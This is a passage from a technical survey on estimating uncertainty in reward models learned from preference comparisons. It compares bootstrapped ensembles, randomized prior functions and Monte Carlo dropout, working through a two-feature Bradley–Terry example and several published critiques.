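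A later variant, the weighted Bayesian bootstrap, adds the prior to the loss as a penalty and gives that penalty a random weight too. The random weight changes the penalty's strength but doesn't move its minimum. In the example, the penalty on w2 is smallest at zero whatever its weight, so the members still agree on w2.

All these schemes train K networks. One way to save computation is to train a single network and estimate how its weights would have moved under new data weights. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, uses the first-order formula

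θ_c ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σ_i (c_i − 1) ∇ℓ_i(θ̂),

where θ̂ are the trained weights, ℓ_i is the loss on example i and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Applied to a resample of the ten comparisons without a dissenting label, the formula gives w1 = 2.64, so the straight-line approximation happens to remove the infinities. It can also only describe networks close to the one already trained. Gibson's results were mixed: in predicting Californian house prices, the method's 95% intervals covered 89% of the true values.

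### When the spread matches a posterior

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the bootstrap with exact inference in logistic regression, which is the same model as Bradley–Terry with a linear reward function. They drew 100 samples from the posterior by MCMC and fitted 100 bootstrapped models to the same data. The two methods gave similar curves and similar estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They also proved that the ratio of the bootstrap's estimate of epistemic uncertainty to the exact Bayesian estimate tends to 1 as the amount of data grows.

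The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that some setting of the parameters describes the true process, that different settings give different predictions, and that the prior does not exclude the truth. Jain and Bates concede that the second and third assumptions can look tenuous for neural networks. The third fails for reward functions, because adding a constant or a shaping term changes the reward function but not the predictions. The theorem can support the spread in a quantity like w1, which the labels determine more precisely as they accumulate, but it does not apply to w2.

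Bootstrap intervals can be less reliable with small samples. In Lopes and colleagues' simulations with skewed data, the 95% intervals for a mean from both Efron's bootstrap and Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap contained the true value in about 88% of trials with 20 observations and 93% with 1,000.

The bootstrap also ignores everything known from outside the data. Rubin's weights follow from Bayes' rule with a Dirichlet process prior over possible data distributions, in the limit where the prior carries no weight. Under the resulting posterior, future comparisons can only repeat those already observed, in unknown proportions. Rubin called the assumptions behind both bootstraps "somewhat peculiar" and warned that the results are sensitive to them. They are a particular problem for reward learning. The ten comparisons never vary x2, so a comparison that did would have probability zero, even though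 it is most important for a reward model to express uncertainty about such comparisons. Gibson lists the inability to include prior knowledge about the parameters as one of the method's main limitations.

### Choosing what to resample

Bootstrapping assumes that the units being resampled are independent. In a data set of preferences, the unit could be the comparison, the question or trajectory it came from, or the person who made it. Which unit is resampled can matter more than the choice of weights.

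Suppose the 1,000 labels in the example come from ten annotators with 100 labels each. Eight of them always pick the option with the larger x1 and two never do, which again makes 800 labels out of 1,000. Resampling individual labels gives w1 a standard deviation of 0.08. Resampling annotators, and keeping all the labels of each one drawn, reproduces the distribution for ten labels, including the 11% chance of no dissent. If the aim is to learn what annotators in general prefer, resampling annotators is right, because the labels come from only ten people. The exact posterior would also be wrong here, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood treats all 1,000 labels as independent. A bootstrap over annotators can therefore be better than the posterior it is supposed to approximate.

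Real annotators' labels are less correlated than this, but even weak correlation greatly increases uncertainty when each person gives many labels. If each person gives m labels, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n labels carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and the standard deviation of w1 rises from 0.08 to 0.26.

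Comparisons that share material raise the same difficulty. If someone ranks four answers to a question, the ranking yields six comparisons, but they are not independent. Twelve ranked demonstrations yield 66 pairs of demonstrations and almost any number of pairs of short fragments. Brown, Goo and colleagues, for instance, drew the random pairs for all five of their networks from a common set of demonstrations. As each network in such a scheme gets more fragments, its data become more like the other networks' data, and the spread from resampling shrinks toward zero even though the number of demonstrations has not changed. It would be safer to resample demonstrations first and cut the fragments afterwards.

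In inverse reinforcement learning, the natural unit to resample is the whole trajectory, because consecutive actions on one trip share a destination. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned reward functions from GPS tracks of people's everyday journeys and of taxi trips to flag unusual ones. They used ten small output heads on a shared network and could require agreement among the heads before raising an alarm. Their text describes a separate resample of the data for each head, but the printed algorithm picks a head at random and then draws its batch from all the trajectories. Without a fixed resample for each head, this would produce an ordinary ensemble of heads. Their prior on the weights is a normal distribution around zero, which pulls every head towards zero in the same way and so adds no spread where there are no data.

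Survey statisticians have long dealt with clustered data, and Aitkin's *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* extends Rubin's method to regression with stratified and clustered samples. Using larger units leaves fewer of them, though. If each annotator is one unit, a project with ten annotators has only ten units, however many labels it collects, and all the small-sample problems return.

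### Why resampling often fails to help deep networks

Resampling has not improved deep ensembles in most image-classification tests, although the bootstrap has good theory behind it and the plain ensemble has little. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suspected that the missing data was the cause, since a network trained on a resample sees only 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling makes the members of an ensemble more varied but individually worse, and deep networks already differ because they start from different weights.

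A year earlier, *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) had tested this explanation. The averaged prediction was less accurate with resampling than with random starting points alone. The control experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. It trained on 31,500 distinct images, the number expected in a resample, but without any duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss came from the missing images, not the repeated ones.

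*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and found that bootstrapped ensembles still gave no benefit over simpler ones. Missing data can explain why resampling hurts, but not why it still doesn't help after this adjustment.

Jain and Bates offer a possible answer by splitting the bootstrap's uncertainty into a part due to training and a part due to the data. They made several reweighted versions of each data set, using Rubin's continuous weights, and trained several networks from different random seeds on each version. They measured the randomness of training by how much predictions differed between seeds on the same version, and the effect of the data by how much the seed-averaged predictions differed between versions. The table gives the effect of the data as a fraction of the randomness of training.

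| Task | Network | Data part ÷ training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | trained from scratch | 0.21 |
| ImageNet images | trained from scratch | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions, 900 images | new layers on a pretrained network | 0.55 |
| News topics | fine-tuned language model | 0.42 |

Training randomness made up the larger part of the uncertainty on all four tasks, and an ordinary ensemble captured most of it. On the news task, which is the most similar of the four to reward modeling, leaving out resampling would miss roughly 30% of the total uncertainty.

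Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of a quantity that is correct in large samples. But their theorem assumes that different parameters give different predictions. Under that assumption, a large data set has one best fit, which every seed should find, so the training part would be close to zero. The training part dominates in real networks because the assumption fails, so the theorem does not show that this part is the right size.

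Reweighting the labels may also have less effect on a high-capacity network. If the network can fit every label perfectly, it can do so with any positive weights, so changing a weight from 0.6 to 1.7 makes little difference. Resampling matters more for simple models. *Why M Heads are Better than One* notes that random starting points do not produce enough variety in convex or shallow models, so losing some data to resampling is usually acceptable. Linear reward heads on a frozen language model are in this class, and all of their spread in the directions that the data determine comes from resampling.

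### A prior draw for each member

Resampling cannot produce uncertainty about w2, because no resample contains a comparison that varies x2. As in the plain ensemble, each member keeps its initial w2. If all members start with w2 at zero, it stays at zero in all of them, and if they start with random values, the bootstrap adds nothing to the spread from initialization.

Osband and colleagues found the same gap in the one-dimensional test described earlier, with ten targets at 0 and the rightmost at 5. Resampling made their networks disagree to the right of the data, because some had trained without the rightmost point. To the left, where every nearby target was 0, the networks all kept predicting 0 with almost no uncertainty, however far the input was from the data.

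Their remedy is to give every member noisy data and its own random draw from the prior. The justification is what they call Lemma 3, which is easiest to follow with a single unknown weight w. Let the prior for w be normal with mean 0 and variance v, and let the data be n measurements y_i, each equal to w plus normal noise of variance u. To train one member, add fresh noise of variance u to every measurement, giving ỹ_i, and draw a value w̃ from the prior. Then choose the w that minimises

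Σ_i (ỹ_i − w)²/u + (w − w̃)²/v.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (Σ_i ỹ_i/u + w̃/v) / (n/u + 1/v).

This is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal itself, and only its mean and variance remain to be checked. Averaged over the random draws, ỹ_i becomes y_i and w̃ becomes 0, which leaves exactly the posterior mean. For the variance, the noise contributes n/u to the variance of the numerator and the prior draw contributes 1/v. Their sum, divided by the square of the denominator, is

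(n/u + 1/v) / (n/u + 1/v)² = 1/(n/u + 1/v),

which is the posterior variance. Each member is therefore an exact and independent draw from the posterior, obtained by ordinary optimisation. The general lemma replaces w with a vector of weights on known features, and the proof has the same two steps.

The added noise and the prior draw are both necessary. Without the noise, the variance is (1/v)/(n/u + 1/v)², which falls with the square of n instead of with n. This is why the spread of members pulled to their own starting points shrank so much faster than the posterior's in the last section. Without the prior draw, the members have no spread before the first measurement. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, extend the result to measurements of unequal precision. Each term must then be weighted by one over its noise variance, and the added noise must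 have that same variance.

The idea can be applied to neural networks in two ways. An anchored ensemble pulls each member's weights towards that member's own draw from the prior, as in the formula above. *RewardUQ* uses a penalty of this kind, but without the noisy data. The second way is to add the prior draw to each member's output, as a randomised prior function. For reward learning from comparisons, the algorithm of Osband and colleagues would run as follows.

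1. Give member k a trainable network f_k with random initial weights.
2. Form its own version of the data, D_k, by resampling units or drawing random weights, and keep it fixed.
3. Draw a second random network p_k, multiply its output by a chosen scale, and never train it.
4. Train f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on D_k.
5. Use r_k = f_k + p_k as the member's reward function.

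Where there are data, f_k learns to compensate for p_k, so the members agree except for differences caused by their resamples. Far from the data, training does not force f_k to cancel p_k, so the differences between the prior functions remain. In a linear model with the right penalty on f_k, adding p_k is equivalent to using an anchor. Because a label has only two possible values, resampling has to replace the normal noise of Lemma 3, and the lemma's guarantee of exactness no longer holds.

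The loss of exactness costs little in the example. Let each member draw w̃1 and w̃2 from the prior, with standard deviation 2, and minimise

−k log σ(w1) − (10 − k) log σ(−w1) + (w1 − w̃1)²/8 + (w2 − w̃2)²/8,

where k comes from the member's own resample. The labels do not affect w2, so each member ends at w2 = w̃2 and the spread is 2, as it should be. A resample without dissent is now harmless too: with k = 10 and w̃1 = 0, the estimate is 2.65 instead of infinity. Over all resamples and prior draws the standard deviation of w1 is 0.78, against 0.75 for the exact posterior.

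| Two-feature example | Spread in w1, 10 labels | Spread in w1, 1,000 labels | Spread in w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Efron's resampling | no finite value (11% of members diverge) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Weights of 2 or 0 | no finite value (about 25% diverge) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Rubin's continuous weights | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Resampling and a random prior draw | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2 |

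In the three schemes that don't draw from a prior, every member starts at zero. The penalty also matters for the additive form, because if f_k can grow without limit, fitting a resample whose labels all agree will still drive the reward difference to infinity, whatever p_k is.

### Evidence for prior functions, and the choice of scale

Osband and colleagues tested the two forms on exploration, where an agent that has received no reward so far needs some reason to look further. In one family of tasks, an agent makes N moves, left or right. Only one sequence of moves earns the reward, and the steps towards it carry a small penalty. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. With ensembles of 20 small networks and N up to 60, bootstrapping alone and bootstrapping with anchored weights both failed on the larger tasks. With additive prior functions, the learning time grew only as about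 the cube of N. In a harder version of the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the ensemble with prior functions was the only method they compared that ever earned a positive reward. These networks predicted future returns, not a person's preferences, but the difficulty is the same as with w2, because the data provide no information and the uncertainty has to come from the prior.

The analyst has to choose the scale of the prior functions. In the pole task, the agent settled early on doing nothing when the scale was too small, and took longer to learn when it was too large. If an agent explores, its results will eventually show which scale works. A fixed set of comparisons provides no such feedback about the regions it doesn't cover. For example, an analyst could not determine from any set of labels along x1 that the prior for w2 should have a standard deviation of 2 rather than 0.2. The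 prior functions also bring back the arbitrary constant. Each p_k shifts its member's rewards by an offset that comparisons cannot correct, so the spread should be computed over reward differences, or after centring each member.

### Whether resampling still helps once there is a prior

Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Nixon and colleagues, whose study they considered too narrow because it used small ensembles on problems with little label noise and scored predictions one input at a time. Scoring one input at a time can miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. Suppose the two-feature example has two new comparisons, each between options that differ only by 1 in x2. Each label has a 50% chance of favouring the larger x2 whether w2 is unknown or known to be zero, so only a joint prediction of the two labels can distinguish these cases. If w2 is known to be zero, the probability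 that both labels favour the larger x2 is 25%. If w2 is unknown with a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 35%, because both labels depend on the same unknown w2.

On synthetic classification tasks with 100 input dimensions, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network when predictions were scored one input at a time. On joint predictions, prior functions gave a large improvement. Adding resampling to prior functions gave no further improvement when the settings were tuned for each task, but it helped when one setting had to serve all tasks. On CIFAR-10, with ensembles of ten networks, resampling gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and giving each example a weight of 2 or 0 did worse than no resampling.

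The results changed when they made the noise uneven by relabelling a quarter of the images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Keeping each image with probability 0.9 or 0.75 now clearly improved the joint predictions, and 0.9 also improved the single ones. Their theory for linear models explains why. When some directions of the input have much more signal relative to noise than others, a prior draw without noisy data cannot reproduce the posterior, and it falls further short as that difference grows. The 0.9 setting performed best, but its weights have only a ninth of the variance that large-sample theory requires. The networks probably gain more from the extra images than they lose from the missing spread.

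Preference data resemble the data in the second experiment more than those in the first, because labellers agree readily about some pairs and split nearly evenly on others, which makes the noise high and uneven. Resampling may therefore help reward models more than its record on clean images suggests, but a direct test is better evidence. Gleave and Irving ran one by training reward models built from language models with and without bootstrapping.

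## Dropout as a distribution over reward functions

An ensemble requires training K networks, whereas Monte Carlo dropout trains only one and produces each sample by switching off a different random set of its units.

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. A dropout mask is one random choice of which units are off. Since any unit may be off, the network cannot rely on just a few of them. Most software divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep the layer's average output the same. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so the finished network uses every unit.

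Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing masks after training. For a reward model the procedure is as follows.

1. Train one network on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, drawing a fresh mask for each comparison.
2. When training is over, draw K new masks.
3. Combine each mask with the trained weights to get a reward function r_k.
4. Treat r_1, …, r_K as posterior samples and take their mean and standard deviation, as with an ensemble.

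The savings are in training and memory. Each sample still needs its own pass through every layer above the lowest one with dropout.

### The variational derivation

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the argument for calling these samples a posterior. The argument uses variational inference, which searches a family of easily sampled distributions q for the one closest to the true posterior P. The closest q has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/P) over draws from q.

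The masks define the family. Let M_i be the learned weight matrix of layer i, and let z_i be a vector of independent random entries, each 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The random weights are

W_i = M_i · diag(z_i).

A zero in z_i sets one column of M_i to zero, which has the same effect as switching off one unit that feeds the layer. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as running the network with dropout. The family contains one distribution for every choice of the matrices M_i, with p fixed.

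Next comes the objective. Write ω for all the random weights together. The divergence from q to the posterior equals

−E_q[log P(D | ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

plus log P(D), which does not depend on q and can be ignored. The first term is small when the sampled networks fit the data, and the second is small when q stays near the prior.

The last step matches both terms to ordinary training. The first is a sum over data points, and a single random mask per point gives an unbiased estimate of it. That is the dropout loss. For the second, assume a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/l² on every weight. The divergence is then roughly the sum over layers of ((1 − p)l²/2)‖M_i‖², apart from a similar term for the biases and a constant. That is weight decay. If the training objective is the average loss over N data points plus λ‖M_i‖² for each layer, the two agree when

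τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ),

where τ is the noise precision, one over the variance of the measurement noise. (Gal and Ghahramani write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formula has p in place of 1 − p.)

Comparisons have labels instead of noisy measurements, so τ is 1 and the formula says the weight decay should be λ = (1 − p)l²/(2N). In the two-feature example, the prior standard deviation is 2, so l² = 1/4. With a dropout rate of 0.5, λ should be 0.00625 for ten comparisons and 0.0000625 for 1,000.

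Gal and Ghahramani presented dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes where each one's output is the next one's input. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) derives the result directly for a neural network with random weights, and this interpretation is more natural for reward models.

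They trained networks with up to five layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then tested them far beyond the range of the data. Ordinary dropout confidently predicted a nonsensical value. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted poorly, but with a wide spread. This spread kept growing with distance from the data for rectified linear units but stayed bounded for tanh units, which saturate, so the choice of unit acts as part of the prior.

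They also compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets, and dropout had the highest test likelihood on all ten. This is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than it looks, because the likelihood also depends on τ, which they tuned on held-out data. On Boston house prices, the log-likelihood was −2.46 with dropout, −2.59 for the same network without dropout, and −2.57 for the better of the other two methods.

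### One mask, one reward function

Reward learning requires the same dropout mask throughout a comparison, a requirement that rarely arises in image classification. A single reward function has to score every frame of both trajectories, or every token of both answers. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out in *Concrete Dropout* that one masked set of weights corresponds to one draw of a function. If the mask changes between frames, each frame gets its reward from a different function, and the total is not the return under any of them.

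Drawing a new dropout mask for every frame can make the return of a long trajectory look too certain. Suppose a trajectory has 100 similar frames, and a mask gives each of them a reward of either 0 or 1.39 with equal chance. Using one mask throughout gives a return of 0 or 139, with a standard deviation of about 69. If each frame gets a new mask, the errors average out and the standard deviation falls to about 7, a tenth of what it should be.

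Using separate masks for the two options has the opposite effect. Any single reward function gives two identical answers with x1 = 1 the same reward, so the difference should be zero in every sample. If each answer gets its own mask, the difference is −1.39, 0 or 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.98. An active-learning method that selects uncertain pairs would then send these identical answers to paid labelers.

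Training should also use one mask per comparison, because the derivation evaluates the likelihood of each comparison at one draw of the weights. In *RewardUQ* the loss uses a single random mask for both answers. By default, standard dropout layers draw a separate mask for each item in a batch, and code for reward models often passes the two answers, or all the frames, through as separate items. The programmer therefore has to store the mask and reuse it. The simplest way to rank many comparisons by their uncertainty is to draw K masks once and apply all K to every comparison.

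### Dropout in the last layer

Many implementations drop units only immediately before the final layer. The earlier layers run once and only the final layer is repeated for each mask, so sampling takes little more computation than a single prediction. Gal and Ghahramani used this design in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gradually rotated an image of a 1 and ran 100 masks on each version. At intermediate angles the network labelled the image a 5, but the outputs for different digits overlapped widely across masks, which suggested that a person should label the image.

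If the last layer of a reward model is linear, one can work out the spread without any sampling. Let e and e′ be the embeddings of two answers and w_j the final weights. With the surviving outputs divided by 1 − p, the variance of the reward difference over masks is

[p/(1 − p)] · Σ_j w_j² (e_j − e′_j)².

*RewardUQ* also implements the normal approximation to the exact posterior for the same layer. Under that approximation, the variance is (e − e′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (e − e′), where H adds up information from all the comparisons, so the variance shrinks in directions that the data cover and stays large in the others. By contrast, the dropout formula depends on the data only through the weights. A feature that strongly affects the reward therefore adds a large variance even when the labels have established its weight well. Weight decay pushes the weight of a feature that no comparison varied towards zero,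 so that feature adds almost no variance.

Like small heads on a frozen model, last-layer dropout cannot separate two answers that have the same embedding.

### Rewards implicit in a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that a language model π_θ, trained to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, reveals its reward function:

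r(x, y) = γ log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + γ log Z(x),

where x is the question, y the answer, and γ the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Z(x) is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels in a comparison. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, applied dropout to this implicit reward. They added a dropout layer near the end of the language model and left it active during fine-tuning. They then ran the model under several dropout masks and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each token's log-probability. Their formula for the standard deviation omits the subtraction of the mean, presumably by mistake. They used these values to bound the probability of an answer from above and below, and then to bound the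 chance that a labeller would prefer it to an answer from the reference model. Their method requests labels for the questions with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights, it usually produced better language models than choosing questions at random, though the results were noisy. They did not try the same selection rule with another source of uncertainty estimates, so the experiments don't isolate dropout's contribution.

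It is hard to get the uncertainty of a whole answer from the uncertainty of each token, because the separate figures don't show whether the tokens vary together. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the log-probability of each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation for the answer is 10 if each mask raises or lowers all of them together, but 1 if they vary independently. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by computing the reward of the whole answer under each mask and then taking the standard deviation of those rewards.

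An advantage of implicit rewards over the output of an ordinary reward model is that samples cannot differ by a meaningless offset shared by all answers to a question. Leaving out the term with Z(x) fixes this offset, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one under every mask.

### The two-feature example at a rate of 0.5

If each feature has its own mask entry, the reward is z1·w1·x1 + z2·w2·x2. Training this model without weight decay on ten comparisons, eight of which favour the larger x1, gives w1 = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Only the passes with z1 = 1 affect this fit, because the prediction is 50% for any w1 when z1 is 0. Half of the sampled reward functions then have a weight of 0 on x1, and the other half have a weight of 1.39. The standard deviation of these weights is 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 given by the normal approximation to the posterior.

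This agreement is a coincidence. With 800 of 1,000 labels in favour, w1 is still 1.39 and the dropout standard deviation is still 0.69, but the posterior standard deviation has fallen to 0.08. Dropout also makes the predictions worse. Its samples give probabilities of 50% and 80% that a label favours the larger x1, which average to 65%, even though 80% of the 1,000 labels favoured it.

Dropout's spread also stops matching the posterior's if the ten labels change. In this model, dropout shows the least uncertainty about w1 when the labellers disagree most. If they split five to five, the best w1 is 0, so w1 is 0 in every sample, whether dropout keeps it or removes it. The spread is then zero, though the posterior still has a standard deviation of about 0.60. If nine of ten agree, dropout's spread rises to 1.10 and the posterior's only to 0.82.

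Without weight decay, w2 keeps its starting value a, as in an ensemble. Its dropout samples are 0 and a, with a standard deviation of |a|/2, which therefore depends on a single random starting value.

Even with the weight decay that the derivation prescribes, dropout's uncertainty about w1 rises slightly when the number of labels grows from ten to 1,000. With ten labels, the fitted w1 is 1.21, exactly the peak of the posterior, and the spread is 0.61. With 1,000 labels, w1 is 1.38 and the spread is 0.69. The fitted w2 shrinks to zero, so both of its samples are zero and it has no spread.

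| Two-feature example | Spread in w1, 10 labels | Spread in w1, 1,000 labels | Spread in w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (normal approximation) | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Dropout at rate 0.5, no weight decay | 0.69 | 0.69 | half the starting value |
| Dropout at rate 0.5, weight decay from the formula | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.55 | practically 0 | 0 |

The last row anticipates Concrete Dropout, discussed below.

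### Does the distribution concentrate?

Osband and colleagues generalised this failure in their Lemma 1, which covers any network, loss, weight penalty and fixed dropout rate between 0 and 1. If the weights minimise the loss averaged over masks and data, plus the penalty, the resulting distribution over functions is the same whether each data point appears once or a thousand times, because duplicating the data set does not change the average. An exact posterior would narrow, since it treats the copies as new independent observations.

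They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived. Real data do not arrive as exact copies, and the lemma assumes that the penalty keeps its strength relative to the average loss, whereas the variational derivation makes λ shrink as N grows. In the two-feature example, however, the weight decay prescribed by that derivation makes the spread increase. The lemma's argument also applies to plain ensembles trained with a fixed penalty. But ensemble members can at least agree closely on inputs they have seen, whereas dropout samples keep varying there unless the network gives the active units very small weights.

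A second calculation by Osband and colleagues covers a layer with more units. Let d units with equal weights jointly estimate the mean of a quantity. With dropout rate p, the ratio of the spread to the estimate is

√(p / (d(1 − p))).

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the spread is 100% of the estimate with one unit, as in the example, 10% with 100 units and 1% with 10,000. These percentages do not depend on the number of observations. Matching the posterior's relative spread for w1 would take about three units for ten labels and about 300 for 1,000, but people don't choose a network's width to match the posterior.

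The consequences are easiest to see in Thompson sampling, where an agent draws one function from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under it, so it explores less as the posterior narrows. Osband and colleagues considered a choice between two slot machines that pay out with slightly different probabilities. Under dropout, the mask always has a fixed chance of removing all the units that favor the better machine. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse machine at a constant rate, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of plays, whereas with a good posterior approximation they grow only logarithmically. In a small network with two hidden layers, the dropout spread did not converge as they added data, while the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably. Dropout also failed on the larger versions of their task in which only one sequence of moves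 is rewarded, even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often the mask changed.

*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) reached a similar conclusion with a variational argument, describing dropout's uncertainty as "effectively fixed in advance" by the dropout probability. That is slightly too strong for deep networks. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads but had almost indistinguishable ones by the end of training, whereas the formula for d units predicts a spread 50% larger at the higher rate. The weights in a deep network can evidently compensate for the rate to some extent. To give sound uncertainty estimates, they would also have to adjust correctly to the amount of data, which the experiment did not vary.

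### Learning the rate

Defenders of dropout accept that a fixed rate is a problem. Gal, Hron and Kendall call it a degeneracy because a network with a fixed rate can eliminate its epistemic uncertainty only by setting its weights to zero, and then it cannot explain the data. They argue that the rate is a parameter of the variational distribution q, so it should be fitted along with the weights and fall to zero as data accumulate.

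The simplest way to choose the dropout rate is to train at several rates and keep the one with the highest likelihood on held-out data. This takes many training runs, particularly if each layer has its own rate, and the search must be repeated when new data arrive. It also optimises predictions, which may not require the right spread of reward functions. With 1,000 labels in the two-feature example, any positive rate lowers the predicted probability below 80%. The search would therefore select a rate of zero, leaving no uncertainty about w1.

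Concrete Dropout learns the rate by gradient descent in a single run. A unit is normally either on or off, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to p. Gal and colleagues replace the on–off choice with a smooth one. For a random number u between 0 and 1, they switch a unit off by the fraction

σ( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t ).

With a small temperature t, such as 0.1, this fraction is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with p. The objective also has to include a part of the KL divergence that ordinary dropout can ignore because it depends only on the rate. For a layer with K units, the full term is approximately

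((1 − p)l²/2)‖M‖² − K·H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of one on–off choice and is largest at p = 0.5, so the entropy term moves the dropout rate towards 0.5. The data lower the rate when dropping units makes the fit worse. Because the whole term is divided by N in the average loss, the effect of the data outweighs it as more data accumulate.

Gal and colleagues tested Concrete Dropout on noisy points from a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates were near 0.5 with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the measured epistemic uncertainty also fell. On the formula for d units, however, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the relative spread, whereas a posterior for a well-determined quantity would narrow about thirtyfold with a thousand times more data. Any further narrowing has to come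 from the weights. In a task where an agent learns to balance a pendulum, the learned rates also fell as the agent gathered experience. On regression benchmarks, Concrete Dropout performed about as well as hand-tuned dropout on likelihood, so its main benefit there was avoiding the search for a dropout rate.

In the two-feature example, the objective can be solved exactly. With one dropout rate for the whole layer, as in Concrete Dropout, the optimal rate for ten labels is 0.30, which gives w1 a spread of 0.55, not far below the posterior's. With 1,000 labels the optimal rate is about 10⁻⁴², so the spread is practically zero. Learning the rate makes the distribution narrow as labels are added, but much too fast. The spread in w2 is still zero at any dropout rate, because weight decay sets w2 itself to zero.

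Larger layers err the other way when data are scarce, because the entropy term grows with the number of units. In a last layer with 2,560 inputs, the term can reach 1,774. With 1,000 comparisons, that is 1.77 per comparison, more than the loss of 0.69 from guessing every label at random. With 62,000 comparisons, it is only 0.03. The learned rate therefore depends heavily on the ratio of units to comparisons, and adding redundant units changes it even though the labels contain no new information. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rate improves the approximation asymptotically, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

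### Objections that learning the rate does not answer

In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found a flaw in the derivation. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, one for each mask, while a normal prior gives every point probability zero. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined and cannot be minimised. Gal and Ghahramani had avoided this problem by adding a little normal noise to each point, and Gal's thesis had instead put both distributions on a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective after subtracting a constant that grows without limit as the noise or the grid spacing shrinks. They call the result the quasi-KL divergence.

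Dropout training therefore minimises a well-defined quantity, but this quantity no longer provides a lower bound on log P(D). Variational methods normally use that bound to choose the prior's width from the training data. Choosing the prior by optimising this quantity instead may only favour settings where the dropout family fits best. Hron and colleagues suggest this could explain why practitioners have to tune the prior's settings on held-out data.

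A variant of dropout that multiplies each unit's output by normal noise has a worse problem. Its Bayesian interpretation uses a prior proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w, and the integral of this prior is infinite. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior's integral is also infinite for logistic regression with one weight and one observation, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a single comparison, so the posterior assigns no meaningful probabilities.

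In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to where dropout places its sampled weight vectors. With two weights, the four possible masks give the corners of a rectangle: (0, 0), (w1, 0), (0, w2) and (w1, w2). Even if the data leave no doubt that both weights are near 3, a dropout rate of 0.5 still sets both to zero in a quarter of the samples. Training can stretch the rectangle but cannot tilt it or move the corner at (0, 0). Because each weight is dropped independently, dropout also cannot represent a posterior in which the sum of two weights is well known but their difference is not, which is common when two features usually vary together.

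They add that the distribution assigns zero probability to the true model. In a regression with ten weights, none of the 1,024 masked versions matched the function that generated the data. This objection is weaker because it applies to any finite ensemble.

The points are all variations on one training run, which also resolves an apparent contradiction about whether dropout explores different solutions. Gal and Ghahramani describe its distribution as highly multimodal, meaning it has many separate peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that the peaks are built into the method and appear even when the true posterior has only one. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) argues that shared weights tie the sampled functions together, so dropout probably represents a single mode. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence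 Closures* (2025) adds that correlation between the samples limits their diversity. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), places dropout outside the group of methods that reach several modes. Dropout on one network therefore leaves out the differences between training runs, which were the larger part of the uncertainty in Jain and Bates's tests.

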